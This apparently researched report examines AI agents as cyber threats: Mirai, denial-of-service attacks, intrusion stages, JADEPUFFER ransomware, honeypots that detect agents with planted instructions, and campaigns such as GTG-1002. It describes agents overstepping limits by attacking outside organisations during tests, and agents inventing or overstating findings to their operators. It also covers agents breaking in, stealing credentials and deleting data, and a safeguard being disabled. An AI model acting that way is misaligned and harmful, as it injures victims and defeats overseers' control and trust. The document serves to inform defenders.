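# AI agents as a cyber threat: botnets, denial-of-service attacks, mass intrusion and new points of attack

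## What botnets, denial-of-service attacks, intrusions and AI agents are

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a computer's command line. It plans a task, acts, reads the result and acts again until it has finished. Companies use agents mostly to write software and do office work. Since 2025 some agents have also broken into real computer systems. How much that changes depends on what attackers could already do without agents, which included hijacking hundreds of thousands of devices, knocking large websites offline, and moving through a company's network after stealing a single password.

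### Botnets

A botnet is a network of devices that an attacker has infected with malicious software and controls as a group, without the owners' knowledge or permission. Each infected device is called a bot, though the word can also mean a chatbot or an automated social media account. The attacker directs the bots through a channel known as command and control, usually a set of servers that the bots contact for instructions.

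The best-documented case is Mirai, which three young men in the United States built in the summer and autumn of 2016. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) reconstructs its history from more than a thousand samples of the malicious software, logs that victims supplied, and honeypots, which are decoy devices set up to attract and record attackers. A bot contacted random internet addresses until a device answered, then tried a few logins from a short built-in list of factory-set usernames and passwords. If one worked, the bot reported the device to the attackers' server, and a separate program logged in and installed Mirai. The newly infected device then searched for others while it waited for attack orders.

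Mirai began spreading on 1 August 2016. In the first minute, 834 devices were searching for others to infect, and within 20 hours Mirai had infected about 64,500. The botnet then held at 200,000 to 300,000 devices for a time and peaked at around 600,000 at the end of November.

A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine without a person's help. *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet*, a plain-language account by Bursztein, who co-wrote the paper, classes Mirai as both a worm, because of how it spread, and a botnet, because its operators could direct the infected devices. The paper uses the more cautious term "worm-like", which seems right. Mirai's bots found the victims, but the attackers' servers infected them, so the original version could not have kept growing without those servers.

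Mirai ran mostly on home routers, security cameras and digital video recorders, which have little computing power. Most of the bots searched for new victims at an estimated rate of under 250 bytes per second, while Slammer, a worm of the early 2000s that infected ordinary computers, reached 1.5 megabytes per second. The devices were attractive because an attacker could easily take over large numbers of them. Manufacturers shipped them with the same default password on every unit, and few buyers changed it. Many had no automatic updates, so known weaknesses stayed open. A camera has no screen to display a warning, and its maker usually can't contact the buyer. Since a handful of manufacturers supplied much of the market, one careless design decision affected a very large number of homes. By contrast, when a later version of Mirai attacked routers belonging to customers of Deutsche Telekom,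 the German internet provider, the company could send out a fix centrally, and infections of that type soon fell.

Owners of a botnet can use it themselves or sell its services. Mirai's makers attacked targets for revenge and extortion, and admitted renting the botnet to other criminal groups, according to FCW's *Mirai botnet perpetrators plead guilty* (2017). One of them also posted the source code on a criminal forum at the end of September 2016, and other people then built their own versions. Antonakakis and colleagues found 33 sets of command-and-control servers that shared no infrastructure. According to Bursztein, the operator of one version confessed that an internet provider in Liberia had paid him $10,000 to attack its competitors.

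Botnets can do more than flood websites. When the US Justice Department announced the guilty pleas in December 2017, it described a second botnet that two of the three men had built from over 100,000 devices, mainly home routers in the United States. They used it for advertising fraud, earning money from false clicks that the hijacked devices made on advertisements. Criminals also use bots as proxies, passing their own traffic through somebody's infected router so that the victim of an attack sees the address of a household that had nothing to do with it.

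### Denial-of-service attacks

A denial-of-service attack makes a website or other service unavailable to its intended users. When the attack comes from many machines at once, it is called a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack. Using many machines increases the volume of traffic and makes defence harder, because a site can block one address more easily than a hundred thousand, most of which belong to ordinary households.

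An attacker can deny service in two broad ways. The first is to fill the network link that connects the target to the internet, so that genuine visitors' traffic no longer fits through. The data can be junk, because only the amount matters. The second is to exhaust the machine at the other end of the link. A web server that has to search a database for every request may fail under a load that its connection carries easily, and each of those requests may look much like one from a real customer. *Understanding and Responding to Distributed Denial-of-Service Attacks* (2024), a guide for American public bodies from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), uses three categories because it separates attacks on the application (the website or program itself) from attacks on the protocols beneath it, the rules by which computers open and maintain connections. An attacker can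 combine all of these in one operation.

Mirai became famous for the volume of traffic it could send. On 21 September 2016 it sent 623 gigabits per second at the website of Brian Krebs, a journalist who covers cybercrime. The site was attacked often, but this attack was 35 times the average size, and Akamai, which had been protecting the site, withdrew its support. Most of Mirai's attacks, however, tried to exhaust the target's resources rather than fill its link. Antonakakis and colleagues counted 15,194 attacks over five months. About a third tried to fill the link, some 40 percent tried to use up the target's capacity for open connections, and another third targeted the application. The groups overlap slightly.

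The attack that most people noticed hit Dyn on 21 October 2016. Dyn ran part of the system that turns the name of a website into the numerical address of a server. Amazon, Netflix, PayPal, Reddit and Twitter all became hard to reach, although nobody had attacked them. The attackers probably weren't after Dyn itself, since the other targets in the same series of attacks were mostly gaming services, and several of the Dyn addresses they attacked handled names for Sony's PlayStation network.

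Botnets of this type are still active, and much larger floods are now possible. Cloudflare's *Aisuru botnet* (2025) reports that an attack by Aisuru, a botnet built largely from routers and cameras, reached 29.7 terabits per second in October 2025. That is nearly fifty times the size of the attack on Krebs.

### Intrusions

A flood stops at the target's front door. An intrusion means gaining and using unauthorised access to a computer system, and the attacker usually hopes that nobody will notice. (Building a botnet also takes intrusions, thousands of small and identical ones, each into a device that hardly anyone is watching.)

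*Common cyber attacks* (2016), from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes most attacks in four stages: survey, delivery, breach and affect. In the survey stage, the attacker collects information about the target, such as its staff's social media profiles and the make of its network equipment, and looks for weaknesses. In the delivery stage, the attacker gets into a position to exploit a weakness, for example by emailing an employee a malicious attachment. In the breach stage, the attacker gains access by exploiting a software flaw, misusing a legitimate feature or taking advantage of a person's mistake. In the affect stage, the attacker carries out the aim of the attack, such as copying confidential files, redirecting payments or wiping machines.

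This order is a simplification, as the NCSC acknowledges, because a persistent attacker repeats stages. The first machine an attacker breaks into is rarely the one that matters. From there the attacker looks around, collects credentials (the passwords, keys and tokens that prove a right of access) and uses them to enter other machines in the same network. Security specialists call this lateral movement. An administrator's account is especially valuable because it gives access to many machines at once and its use looks legitimate.

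Professionals use a more detailed vocabulary from MITRE, an American non-profit organisation whose ATT&CK catalogue sorts attackers' methods by purpose. It has 15 purposes, or "tactics", including reconnaissance, initial access, credential access, lateral movement, command and control, exfiltration (stealing data) and impact (disrupting or destroying it). MITRE's *Updates* (2026) describes the catalogue's latest release, which added methods that rely on AI and placed them within the same scheme. Their fit within the scheme is weak evidence about how much AI has changed attacks, because an attacker who uses an AI agent still has to get in, move around and take something. The list of purposes would be the same even if agents had made every step ten times faster.

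The labour involved in an attack varies a great deal. In an untargeted attack, the NCSC explains, the attacker tries as many devices or people as possible and does not care which of them succumb. Mirai worked this way. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a particular organisation and may spend months on the groundwork. Targeted attacks often do more damage because the attacker tailors them to one victim's systems and staff, but the work this takes has made them hard to carry out in large numbers.

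### AI agents

A language model on its own produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by surrounding it with ordinary software, called a scaffold, which gives the model a task and a list of tools. The model's reply can include a request to use a tool, say to open a file or run a program. The scaffold carries out the request and adds the result to the text the model reads before its next reply. This loop ends when a reply contains no tool request. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls each pass through the loop a turn. Answering a question about which files are in a folder takes two or three turns. Restructuring part of a large program can take dozens of tool calls.

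*A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) divides the loop more finely, into eight stages, from taking in the task, through planning and choosing an action, to observing what happened and reviewing the work. Simple agents skip some of them. On this account, an agent differs from a bare model because it works towards a goal over many passes instead of answering in one, and the outcome of each action affects the choice of the next.

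Anthropic's *Loop engineering* gives the harmless example of asking an agent to add a "like" button to a website. The agent reads the site's code to see how the existing buttons work, edits the relevant files and runs the site's tests, which are small programs that check whether everything still works. Suppose one test fails because the site's database has nowhere to store the number of likes. The error message goes back to the model, which proposes a change to the database, though nobody had told it about the database beforehand. The agent makes the change, runs the tests again, and hands over the result when they pass. Nothing guarantees that the button is right, and *Loop engineering* says only that the agent returns something it "believes works".

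A script is a program that carries out a fixed list of steps. A script for the same job would insert particular lines at a particular place in a particular file. If a colleague had renamed that file, the script would stop with an error. A good programmer can write instructions for handling such problems, but only for the ones they foresee.

Mirai and its descendants were scripts in this sense. In November 2016, a faulty version of Mirai disabled about 900,000 of Deutsche Telekom's routers while trying to infect them. Its operator said at his trial that he had only wanted to control the routers silently. The program kept disabling them, even though this defeated his purpose, because it contained no instructions for handling that failure. An AI agent might have changed its approach after the first few routers failed.

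Anthropic's *Building Effective AI Agents* describes agents as able to recover from errors and adapt to what they find, unlike software that follows predefined paths. This is a vendor's description of its own product, though, and agents differ widely in how well they do it. An agent also has to run a large model at every turn, and two attempts at the same task can go differently. Mirai ran on cheap cameras, cost almost nothing per victim and did the same thing every time. A script is the better tool for a job that never varies, but an attacker can use both, since an agent can write a script, run it, and rewrite it when it fails.

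### Three questions

What agents add to the older threats probably varies by threat. Mirai needed a few dozen factory logins and a great many cameras, and judgement would probably not have helped it much. A targeted intrusion needs skilled attention at almost every stage, and that work suits an agent's loop of trying something, reading the result and adjusting.

A company that deploys an AI agent usually gives it credentials and lets it read emails, documents and web pages written by outsiders. This enlarges the company's attack surface, meaning all the points at which an attacker could try to enter or influence its systems. The text the agent reads becomes one of those points, because an outsider can plant instructions in it, a technique called prompt injection.

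Technical novelty is a poor guide to whether the danger is growing step by step or about to jump. BASHLITE, an older family of malicious software, had already broken into devices by guessing default passwords. Mirai made modest improvements, using a longer list of passwords and searching for devices faster, and produced a record flood of traffic within two months of its first infection. By the end of the following February, after some network operators had apparently acted against it, it had shrunk to about 100,000 devices.

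## Three kinds of threatening agent, and how autonomous each is

Reports of "rogue" or "malicious" AI agents cover three situations. An attacker may run an agent to break into other people's systems, much as Mirai's makers ran their program against cameras. An outsider may hijack an agent that a company uses for ordinary work, usually by prompt injection. Or an agent may break into something with no attacker involved, because the break-in helps it finish a task its user set. The victim's logs can look much the same in all three cases, but who is responsible and who can stop it vary.

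### Attacker-run, hijacked and overreaching agents

When an attacker runs the agent, blame seems simple because someone intended harm. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) argues that agents still complicate blame by spreading responsibility across users, model providers, scaffold developers and others. That may be right when a hired security tester's agent accidentally damages a client's system, but it does little to excuse a criminal who chose both the agent and its target.

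An attacker-run agent is harder to stop. If the operator rents a model from a company such as Anthropic, the company can close the account once it notices the misuse. But the operator can instead download an open-weight model, whose files anyone can obtain, and run it on private machines. Then there is no account to close, and the victim's defenders, the police or whoever hosts the attacker's servers must intervene.

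A hijacked agent belongs to someone who does not want to take part in the attack. The attacker is to blame for the hijacking, but the owner chose the agent's credentials, which determine how much damage a hijacker can do. The owner can also end the attack by switching the agent off or revoking those credentials.

Some cases fall between hijacked and attacker-run agents. Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, reports in *Proof Over Prediction* that attackers have taken over exposed AI servers and used them to run offensive agents against third parties without the owners' knowledge. The servers are hijacked, but the agents work for the attackers from the start, so it makes more sense to call them attacker-run. The servers' owners can still cut them off.

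An overreaching agent has no attacker behind it. Irregular's *Emergent Cyber Behavior* describes experiments in which agents turned to offensive actions under ordinary designs and deployment practices. One contributing factor was unrestricted access to general-purpose tools, such as the ability to run any code or command. Overreaching agents have also affected real systems. Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that Claude models had targeted outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. Responsibility lies mainly with the people who deployed the agent and set its limits, and partly with the model's developer. They want to stop the agent from overreaching, and can do so if they are monitoring it.

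These differences affect how well a common precaution works, which is making an agent ask a person before it takes a risky step. Happe and colleagues call this a safety measure rather than a security measure. It lets a well-meaning user prevent an accident, but an attacker can approve the attack. Deepwatch's *Active Exploitation, AI-Orchestrated Attacks, RCE, Session Hijacking* reports that one attacker disabled the approval step altogether. Approval should help most against overreaching agents. It helps against hijacked agents only if the user can tell that a request is strange, which is difficult when the agent has already taken many steps that the user didn't see.

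### Autonomy is a matter of degree

How autonomous any of these agents is depends on at least four separate questions: who chooses the target, who chooses the steps, who approves the risky ones, and who recovers from errors. An agent can be autonomous in some of these respects and not others. Mirai picked its own victims and broke in without anyone's approval, but it was a script with fixed steps and no way to recover from errors. With a security tester's agent, the client might name the target and the tester might approve each risky action, while the agent works out what to try and what to do when an attempt fails.

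Accounts of attacks often give only the share of the work that AI did, as Anthropic did for GTG-1002, a Chinese state-sponsored campaign it detected in September 2025. This share is a fair guide to how much labour the attacker saved, but a poor measure of autonomy. If an agent runs 990 routine searches and a person types ten commands, including the choice of victim and the order to steal the data, AI did 99 percent of the work by number of commands, but the person made the decisions that mattered. Mirai, which contained no AI, would score close to 100 percent if the same measure were applied to its software.

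The share also doesn't measure whether the agent's work achieved anything. Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, investigated a 2026 campaign in which an agent built on the Chinese model DeepSeek found targets and began attacks without human intervention. The confirmed damage came from manual work that the operator did alongside the agent. IT Brew's *Unit 42 uncovers AI-enabled autonomous hacking campaign* reports more than 460 targets and three confirmed successes.

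### JADEPUFFER

JADEPUFFER is the hardest case for these definitions. Its discoverers described this ransomware operation as entirely the work of a language model. Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts a victim's data so that the attacker can demand money for the key. The cloud security company Sysdig published the original report, *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026), on 1 July. Clark calls JADEPUFFER an "agentic threat actor", meaning an operator whose ability to attack comes from an AI agent rather than from tools that a person operates.

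The agent entered through a known flaw in Langflow, an open-source tool for building AI applications, on a server reachable from the internet. It searched that server for credentials and looked for other machines nearby. The real target was a separate production server with a database. The agent encrypted 1,342 configuration records there, deleted the originals, left a ransom note and then deleted whole databases. It never stored or sent the encryption key, so by Clark's account the victim could not have recovered the records even by paying. According to a comment in the agent's code, a backup existed on another server, but Clark found no evidence of one.

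Sysdig captured the code the agent sent but could not see the agent's instructions or settings. Clark therefore had to infer that a model was controlling the agent, and his four reasons vary in strength.

The code was full of explanations, including which databases were most worth destroying. Language models habitually annotate commands, while people rarely annotate ones they will use only once. This is good evidence that a model wrote the code, though a person could have run it. The speed of the repairs is stronger evidence of autonomy. When a new administrator account failed, a 15-line correction aimed at the likely cause arrived 31 seconds later, and similar repairs recurred across more than 600 distinct pieces of code. A person could hardly have read the error, diagnosed it and written the fix in that time, and a prewritten script could have made these repairs only if its author had foreseen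 each failure.

Clark also reports that the agent acted on free text planted on the target in a way that required understanding it, which a scanning program could not have done, and that it did so again in sessions weeks apart. The planted text suggests that the Langflow server was a decoy, which would explain how Sysdig recorded so much. Clark's remaining reason is that the payment address in the ransom note is a standard example from Bitcoin's documentation. A model could have reproduced it from its training data, in which case any ransom would have gone to a stranger. But the address is also a live wallet that has received about 46 bitcoin, so the operator may have supplied it, and Clark leaves the question open.

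Press coverage claimed more than this evidence supports. *AI agent ran a full ransomware attack solo, Sysdig says* (Constantin, 2026) repeated a description of the case as an attack with "no human directing it", and Happe and colleagues cite it as a ransomware operation that a language model performed entirely. Clark has since qualified the claim. According to HSToday's *The ‘First’ AI-Run Ransomware Attack Still Needed a Human to Begin*, he told CyberScoop that a person had "set up and pointed the operation", provided its servers and chosen the victim. ITPro's *It’s a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading* adds that the person found the initial credentials. Clark had originally reported that the origin of the database credentials was unknown. Sysdig never saw the agent's instructions, so some of this account of the person's role is probably also inference, though a sensible one.

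So a person chose the target, and the agent chose the steps and recovered from errors. Probably nobody approved the risky steps, because 31 seconds leaves little time for approval, but Sysdig could not see the settings that would show whether anyone did. The four questions also leave out who supplies the means of attack. In this case, the agent already had an administrator's password when it reached the database server. Without the password, it might have found another way to the data, or the operation might have ended at the Langflow server.

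The human contribution is decisive for responsibility, because an attacker ran the JADEPUFFER agent and is guilty of extortion. It matters less for the scale of the threat, since picking a victim and renting a few servers takes much less skill than the work the agent did. Clark concludes that the skill needed to run ransomware has dropped to the cost of running an agent. That seems a little strong, because by his own account the techniques were old and the machines neglected, and an extortionist who destroys the data gives the victim no reason to pay. Still, *JadePuffer Returns With Ransomware Designed to Wipe AI Models* (Mascellino, 2026) reported a follow-up campaign on 20 July.

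### How to tell that an attacker is an agent

Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, began looking for attacking agents in late 2024. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2024) describes decoy servers that accepted remote logins and looked easy to break into. Login messages, files and the output of common commands contained requests for a language model to do something odd before continuing. An ordinary script would ignore these requests, but a person might comply, so the researchers also timed the replies. Their own test agents, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, typically answered within 1.7 seconds, while people needed several seconds to read and type. Most scripts were as fast as the agents, so a visitor counted as a confirmed agent only if it both followed the request and replied quickly.

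Palisade ran the decoys on ten internet addresses in various countries, gave them sensitive-looking names and listed them on search engines that hackers use. In about three months, the decoys recorded 8,130,731 attempts. Eight came from potential agents, meaning visitors that responded to the planted text. One of these often took more than ten seconds between commands, so it was probably a person. *Hunting for AI Hackers*, a slightly earlier account of the project, lists seven potential agents and one confirmed agent.

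By December 2025 the dashboard for Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot* showed 16,629,593 interactions, with 14 potential agents, from seven internet addresses, and three confirmed. The rate of potential agents had stayed at roughly one per million interactions, or fallen slightly, during a year in which Anthropic caught state-sponsored attackers using agents against about thirty organisations.

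These numbers are too small to support a trend. A false-positive rate of one visitor in a million would have been enough to produce all eight of the early detections. The test could also have missed many agents. Reworr and Volkov acknowledge that their decoys covered a narrow slice of the internet and would miss attackers who go after better-protected targets. Most of what reaches an exposed server of this kind is routine probing, which a script can do. The low count is therefore decent evidence that agents had not taken over mass scanning by the end of 2025, but almost no evidence about targeted intrusions.

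Planted instructions are also becoming less reliable, because developers train models to resist them. Agents can learn to spot decoys, too. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which an agent correctly identified common honeypots 97 percent of the time with a list of clues, and 19 percent without it. The paper's own decoys work even if the agent ignores planted instructions. To get the credentials it is seeking, the agent must first do something revealing, such as write a short record of a change, and the wording helps to identify the model.

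Pasquini and colleagues identified the right model from 15 candidates about 90 percent of the time. In a separate test, they identified the right scaffold from four candidates in 92 percent of runs. When they told six models to give a false name, the models' writing still helped identify them. These tests used only known candidates, however. The part of the system that judges writing style picks the closest match among the models it has on file, so it would mislabel a model not on file.

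Most organisations have to rely on their ordinary logs to spot an agent. Dekel and Fakterman (2026), in *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, tracked campaigns for Unit 42 in which people gained the first foothold and then handed over to an agent. The handover was visible in the timing of commands. Faisal (2026), in *Hackers' AI Agents Ran Real Break-Ins at Machine Speed*, gives the median gap as 23.9 seconds under a person and 1.4 seconds under the agent. The agents also grouped their commands under headings, commented on them at length and, in more than half of the campaigns, left notes of their reasoning in the scripts.

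None of these signs is conclusive. Scripts are also fast, and a person can paste in heavily commented code from a chatbot. Together the signs are stronger evidence, especially when fitting corrections follow errors within seconds. Attackers who read the same research can presumably hide some of these signs.

eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Helped Breach an Enterprise Network in Under 10 Hours* describes an extortionist who claimed during ransom negotiations to have used AI. Extortionists have reason to exaggerate, but Unit 42 also found better evidence in that case, including several agents working in parallel and structured files that passed information from one session to the next.

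When an agent carries out an attack, the person behind it may be harder to identify. Investigators often link attacks to a group by the code it reuses. As Faisal points out, agents write new code for each victim, so this method becomes less reliable. Defenders could identify the model used in an attack and still have little idea who was running it.

### Why there is no reliable total

Nobody knows how many attacks agents carry out. A model provider can see misuse of its own accounts, but not what people do with a rival's model or with an open-weight model on their own machines. Honeypots record only the attackers that find them. Security companies see their clients' networks and occasionally learn more when an attacker makes a mistake. Unit 42, for example, identified the DeepSeek agent because its operator had left logs and configuration files exposed. Adding these sources together would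 count some attacks twice and miss others.

Some large published figures include attacks that may not have come from AI agents. Zenity's decoys recorded nearly 10,000 attempted attacks on AI infrastructure, but a person or a simple script could have made any of them. Hijacked and overreaching agents are even harder to count because they often act with valid credentials from inside a legitimate company. If the company doesn't notice an incident, or notices but doesn't disclose it, the incident won't appear in anyone's figures.

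## Attackers who use agents to break into many organisations

Attackers have usually had to choose between using the same attack on many victims, as Mirai's makers did, and tailoring an attack to a single victim. Intrusion at scale means each operator attacks more organisations while still tailoring the attack to each one.

Whether an attack counts as intrusion at scale does not depend on the technique used. Someone who breaks into ten companies in a week through flaws that defenders already know about meets the definition, but someone who spends a year devising an ingenious way into one ministry does not. A gang that attacks twice as many companies by hiring twice as many hackers does not meet it either.

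### How agents multiply an operator's work

One person can start twenty agents almost as easily as one and have them work on different targets at the same time. Often a lead agent divides a job among other agents. A group of agents working together like this is called a swarm.

Agents also keep going. Much of an intrusion is tedious work, such as listing services, trying credentials and reading configuration files, and most of it leads nowhere. An agent can do this for hours, and it can save notes on each target so that a later session resumes where the last one stopped. (Security specialists use the word "persistence" for something else, an attacker's lasting access to a compromised machine.)

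Unlike a script, an agent can adjust to an unfamiliar network. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes attackers whom the company banned between December 2025 and August 2026. Many of the criminals among them did not understand the systems they were attacking. They gave an agent a general goal, such as finding out what a stolen password would open, and let it work out the details. Anthropic concludes that an obscure set-up no longer protects anyone, which is probably too strong. But obscurity protected companies mainly by using up attackers' time, and attackers who use agents need to spend less of it.

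Attackers also have to sort through the data they steal. One of the banned attackers copied a mailbox of 15,000 messages. At ten seconds a message, a person would need about 42 hours to look through it before starting on the next victim's. An agent can do the first reading and pass on the few messages that matter.

Agents save labour only if the operator can trust their results. If someone has to check everything the agents report, that person's working hours again limit the number of targets.

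### The GTG-1002 campaign

The first detailed account of such an operation is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and spent the next ten days mapping it, banning accounts as it found them. It attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labels GTG-1002. MITRE, which has catalogued the campaign, says more cautiously that the group has a "likely China nexus". The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries.

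The operators used Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, inside a framework they built. The framework split each intrusion into small technical jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and gave them to separate Claude agents. It also tracked progress and moved each operation from one stage to the next. Most of the tools were free, standard programs that security testers use, and the group put its engineering effort into connecting them to the model. Claude's safeguards did not prevent the campaign, which was eventually detected because of its sustained activity.

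A person started each operation by naming a target. Agents then scouted it on their own, listing its services and looking for weaknesses. They worked on several targets at once and kept separate records for each. After finding a weakness and testing a way to exploit it, they wrote up their findings for a person, who had to approve the break-in.

Once inside, the agents collected credentials, worked out which systems each credential opened and mapped the network. A person reviewed the credentials and authorised their use for lateral movement. The agents had the most freedom in the last stage, when they searched databases, sorted the contents by intelligence value and wrote a summary. A person then made the final decision about what to take.

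Anthropic estimates, from the pace and volume of requests, that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. At the peak there were thousands of requests, at a rate of several operations per second. Anthropic's timings for two typical jobs are more useful for judging scale. Finding a weakness and preparing to exploit it took one to four hours of the agents' time and two to ten minutes of a person's. Extracting and sorting a database took two to six hours of the agents' time and five to twenty minutes of a person's.

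At those rates, a person who did nothing but review could run at least six jobs of the first type at once, or about 25 using the middle of each range. These numbers overstate what an attacker could manage, because they leave out the work of choosing targets, building the framework and checking whether the agents' reports were true.

Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. It reported credentials that did not work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. The operators therefore had to verify its results, which Anthropic calls an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. False findings can also put an intruder at risk, since a failed login may alert the victim.

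Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions by GTG-1002. A spy agency may still consider that a success, because access to one large technology company can be more useful than access to all the organisations that kept the agents out, and the group apparently passed its access to other teams for longer-term spying. Anthropic also wrote that less experienced groups might now be able to carry out similar attacks. GTG-1002 is not evidence of this, since Anthropic described it as well resourced and professionally coordinated.

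### What the sceptics doubted

Several security researchers were unconvinced. Toby Murray, a computer security expert at the University of Melbourne, pointed out that Anthropic had a business interest in publicising both the danger and its own ability to counter it. He also said the company had not given hard evidence of which tasks the model performed or how closely people supervised it. Other critics said that attackers had automated such work with the same tools for years, or found it odd that the model had worked so well for spies when it often frustrated paying customers.

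These doubts were hard to settle because Anthropic did not name any victims in its account or list any of the technical traces, such as the attackers' internet addresses, that other companies could use to search their own records for the same group.

Later evidence has answered the doubt about whether agents can do this work at all. Other companies have since described similar operations, using different evidence. Anthropic sees what attackers ask its models to do. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigates break-ins from the victim's side. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes a campaign that Mandiant traced. Two security companies, Acronis and Straiker, examined attackers' own systems in *BOSSAI* and *CARLIY0S*. It's unlikely that all four companies mistook ordinary automation for agents. Anthropic's 2026 account also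 lists attackers' addresses and domains, which its first account did not.

The figures for GTG-1002 are less well supported. MITRE restates Anthropic's account, so it doesn't independently confirm it, and the 80 to 90 percent figure is Anthropic's own estimate. The critics were right that the tools were ordinary, which Anthropic had already said, but attackers don't need new tools to break into many organisations.

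Murray's point about business interests now applies to nearly everyone who publishes on the subject. Google sells both models and security services, and Acronis, Straiker and Palo Alto Networks sell protection. But some of their findings make the threat look less serious, such as Acronis's long account of how often one attacker's agents failed.

### The 2026 cases

In Mandiant's case, a suspected criminal broke into an organisation's cloud systems and built a multi-agent framework from a coding chatbot, a prompt and some written instructions. The agents then scanned for other organisations' credentials and collected thousands of them. They dealt with technical faults without an operator, and their traffic looked legitimate because it came from the first victim's addresses. According to ITPro, the planning, building and theft took less than six hours in total.

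A credential may have expired or open nothing of value, so thousands of credentials could lead to far fewer intrusions. It is also unclear who was responsible. SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* attributes the campaign to TeamPCP, a criminal group that tampers with open-source software, while SiliconANGLE treats that group as a separate subject.

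When Google published this case in September 2026, it said it had not yet seen attackers use a fully autonomous system in the wild, but by 16 November it had seen one. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that the system, exploit_agent, identified flaws that developers had just fixed and attacked organisations that had not yet installed the fixes, without a person directing each step. It favoured speed over stealth and left conspicuous traces. *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026) adds that Google found victims' data on the attackers' server but did not disclose how many organisations the attackers had broken into.

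Anthropic had already called GTG-1002 the first documented attack "largely executed without human intervention at scale". The two claims to be first can both be true, because people approved each major step of the GTG-1002 campaign.

The table compares these cases with the others that companies published in 2026. It includes the campaigns that Dekel and Fakterman tracked for Unit 42.

| Case and source | Operators | Targets | Division of work | Known outcome |
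|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, 2025 (Anthropic) | Chinese state-sponsored group | About 30 organisations | People chose targets and approved major steps; agents did most of the rest | A handful of intrusions |
| Six-hour credential theft (SiliconANGLE) | Suspected criminal | One organisation's cloud, then third parties | The attacker made the first break-in and set up the agents; they scanned, stole credentials and fixed faults | Thousands of credentials |
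| exploit_agent (Matthews) | Russian-speaking hackers | Particular interest in French media, entertainment and education websites | The system found flaws and attacked without step-by-step direction | Stolen data; number of victims undisclosed |
| GTG-20006 (Anthropic) | Russian espionage group | More than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe | People chose targets and refined the workflows; agents ran much of the operation | Email from at least eight organisations; over 300,000 national identity records |
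| GTG-50014 (Anthropic) | Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a data-extortion group | Companies in several industries, and their customers | Operators set general goals; agents explored networks and extracted data | Several large thefts, one affecting about 200 customers of a single supplier |
| GTG-10007 (Anthropic) | Chinese-speaking group, including two undergraduates | About 50 organisations | Agents scouted targets and looked for flaws; people took part in some intrusions | Data from an education company and a government agency; access to a retailer |
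| GTG-50020 (Anthropic) | Russian-speaking criminal | About 30 AI companies in four days, after earlier targets | The operator set the scope; agents scouted and attacked in parallel | Credentials from one AI supplier; no access to an unreleased Claude model |
| GTG-50029 (Anthropic) | One French-speaking hacktivist | 42 organisations, including European parties and media | Agents scouted, reviewed code and checked findings | Access to at least 14 |
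| BOSSAI (Acronis) | One person in Taiwan | Hundreds of organisations in 11 countries | Twelve agents with little supervision | Breaches at universities and emergency services |
| CARLIY0S (Straiker) | Established criminal group | More than 400 Latin American banks and financial institutions | Models analysed targets, developed attacks and coordinated operations | A database of 4,493 stolen records |
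| Unit 42 campaigns (Dekel and Fakterman) | Attackers in several campaigns | Networks with more than one type of system | People made the initial break-in; agents took over | Intrusions that left distinctive traces |

### Small teams with shared tools

The clearest example of intrusion at scale is the hacktivist who, working alone in the spring of 2026, attacked 42 organisations and got inside at least 14 of them. The stolen data included political donors' details and about 140,000 records of people's political opinions. The hacktivist also built a search engine that let anyone look up people linked to the political movement, filled it with tens of millions of rows from these and older thefts, and published it on the dark web. Breaking in, reading the stolen data and building the search engine would normally have taken a team.

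It's harder to say how much skill such a person needs. Anthropic argues that attackers no longer need to be sophisticated to carry out sophisticated attacks. But many of the operators in the table were fairly sophisticated. CARLIY0S belongs to a group some of whose members have attacked Latin American financial institutions for more than a decade, and had moved from manual hacking to scripts before they used agents. One of the two Chinese undergraduates had been an intern at a security company and was applying for a job in offensive operations at another. The BOSSAI operator ran the kind of system that Acronis thinks many professionals would like to build for their own work.

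Anthropic also studied 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that high-risk attackers now differ from low-risk ones in how well they organise AI to do the work, rather than in technical skill. The sample includes only attackers whom Anthropic caught, so it may miss the most careful ones. Still, the finding fits the cases in the table, where the operators put much of their effort into workflows, stored instructions and dividing work among agents.

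Attackers can also download much of that organisation ready-made. Security testers use published frameworks that let agents carry out a penetration test, an authorised attack that looks for weaknesses. Straiker found that CARLIY0S was built on one of these frameworks, PentAGI, and Google saw a different attacker scan organisations across Asia with a tool based on it. According to Anthropic, the hacktivist and the criminal who attacked AI companies also used public frameworks like these. By the end of October 2026, intrusions with such frameworks had become frequent enough that Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) gave defenders guidance on them. GTG-1002 had needed to build its own framework a year earlier.

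Some attackers did not pay for the models they used. The hacktivist ran the whole month-long campaign on stolen API keys, the credentials that let software use a paid service. One of the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates used a victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The key's owner is billed for the attacker's use, and to the model's provider the activity looks like a legitimate customer's.

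### What people still did

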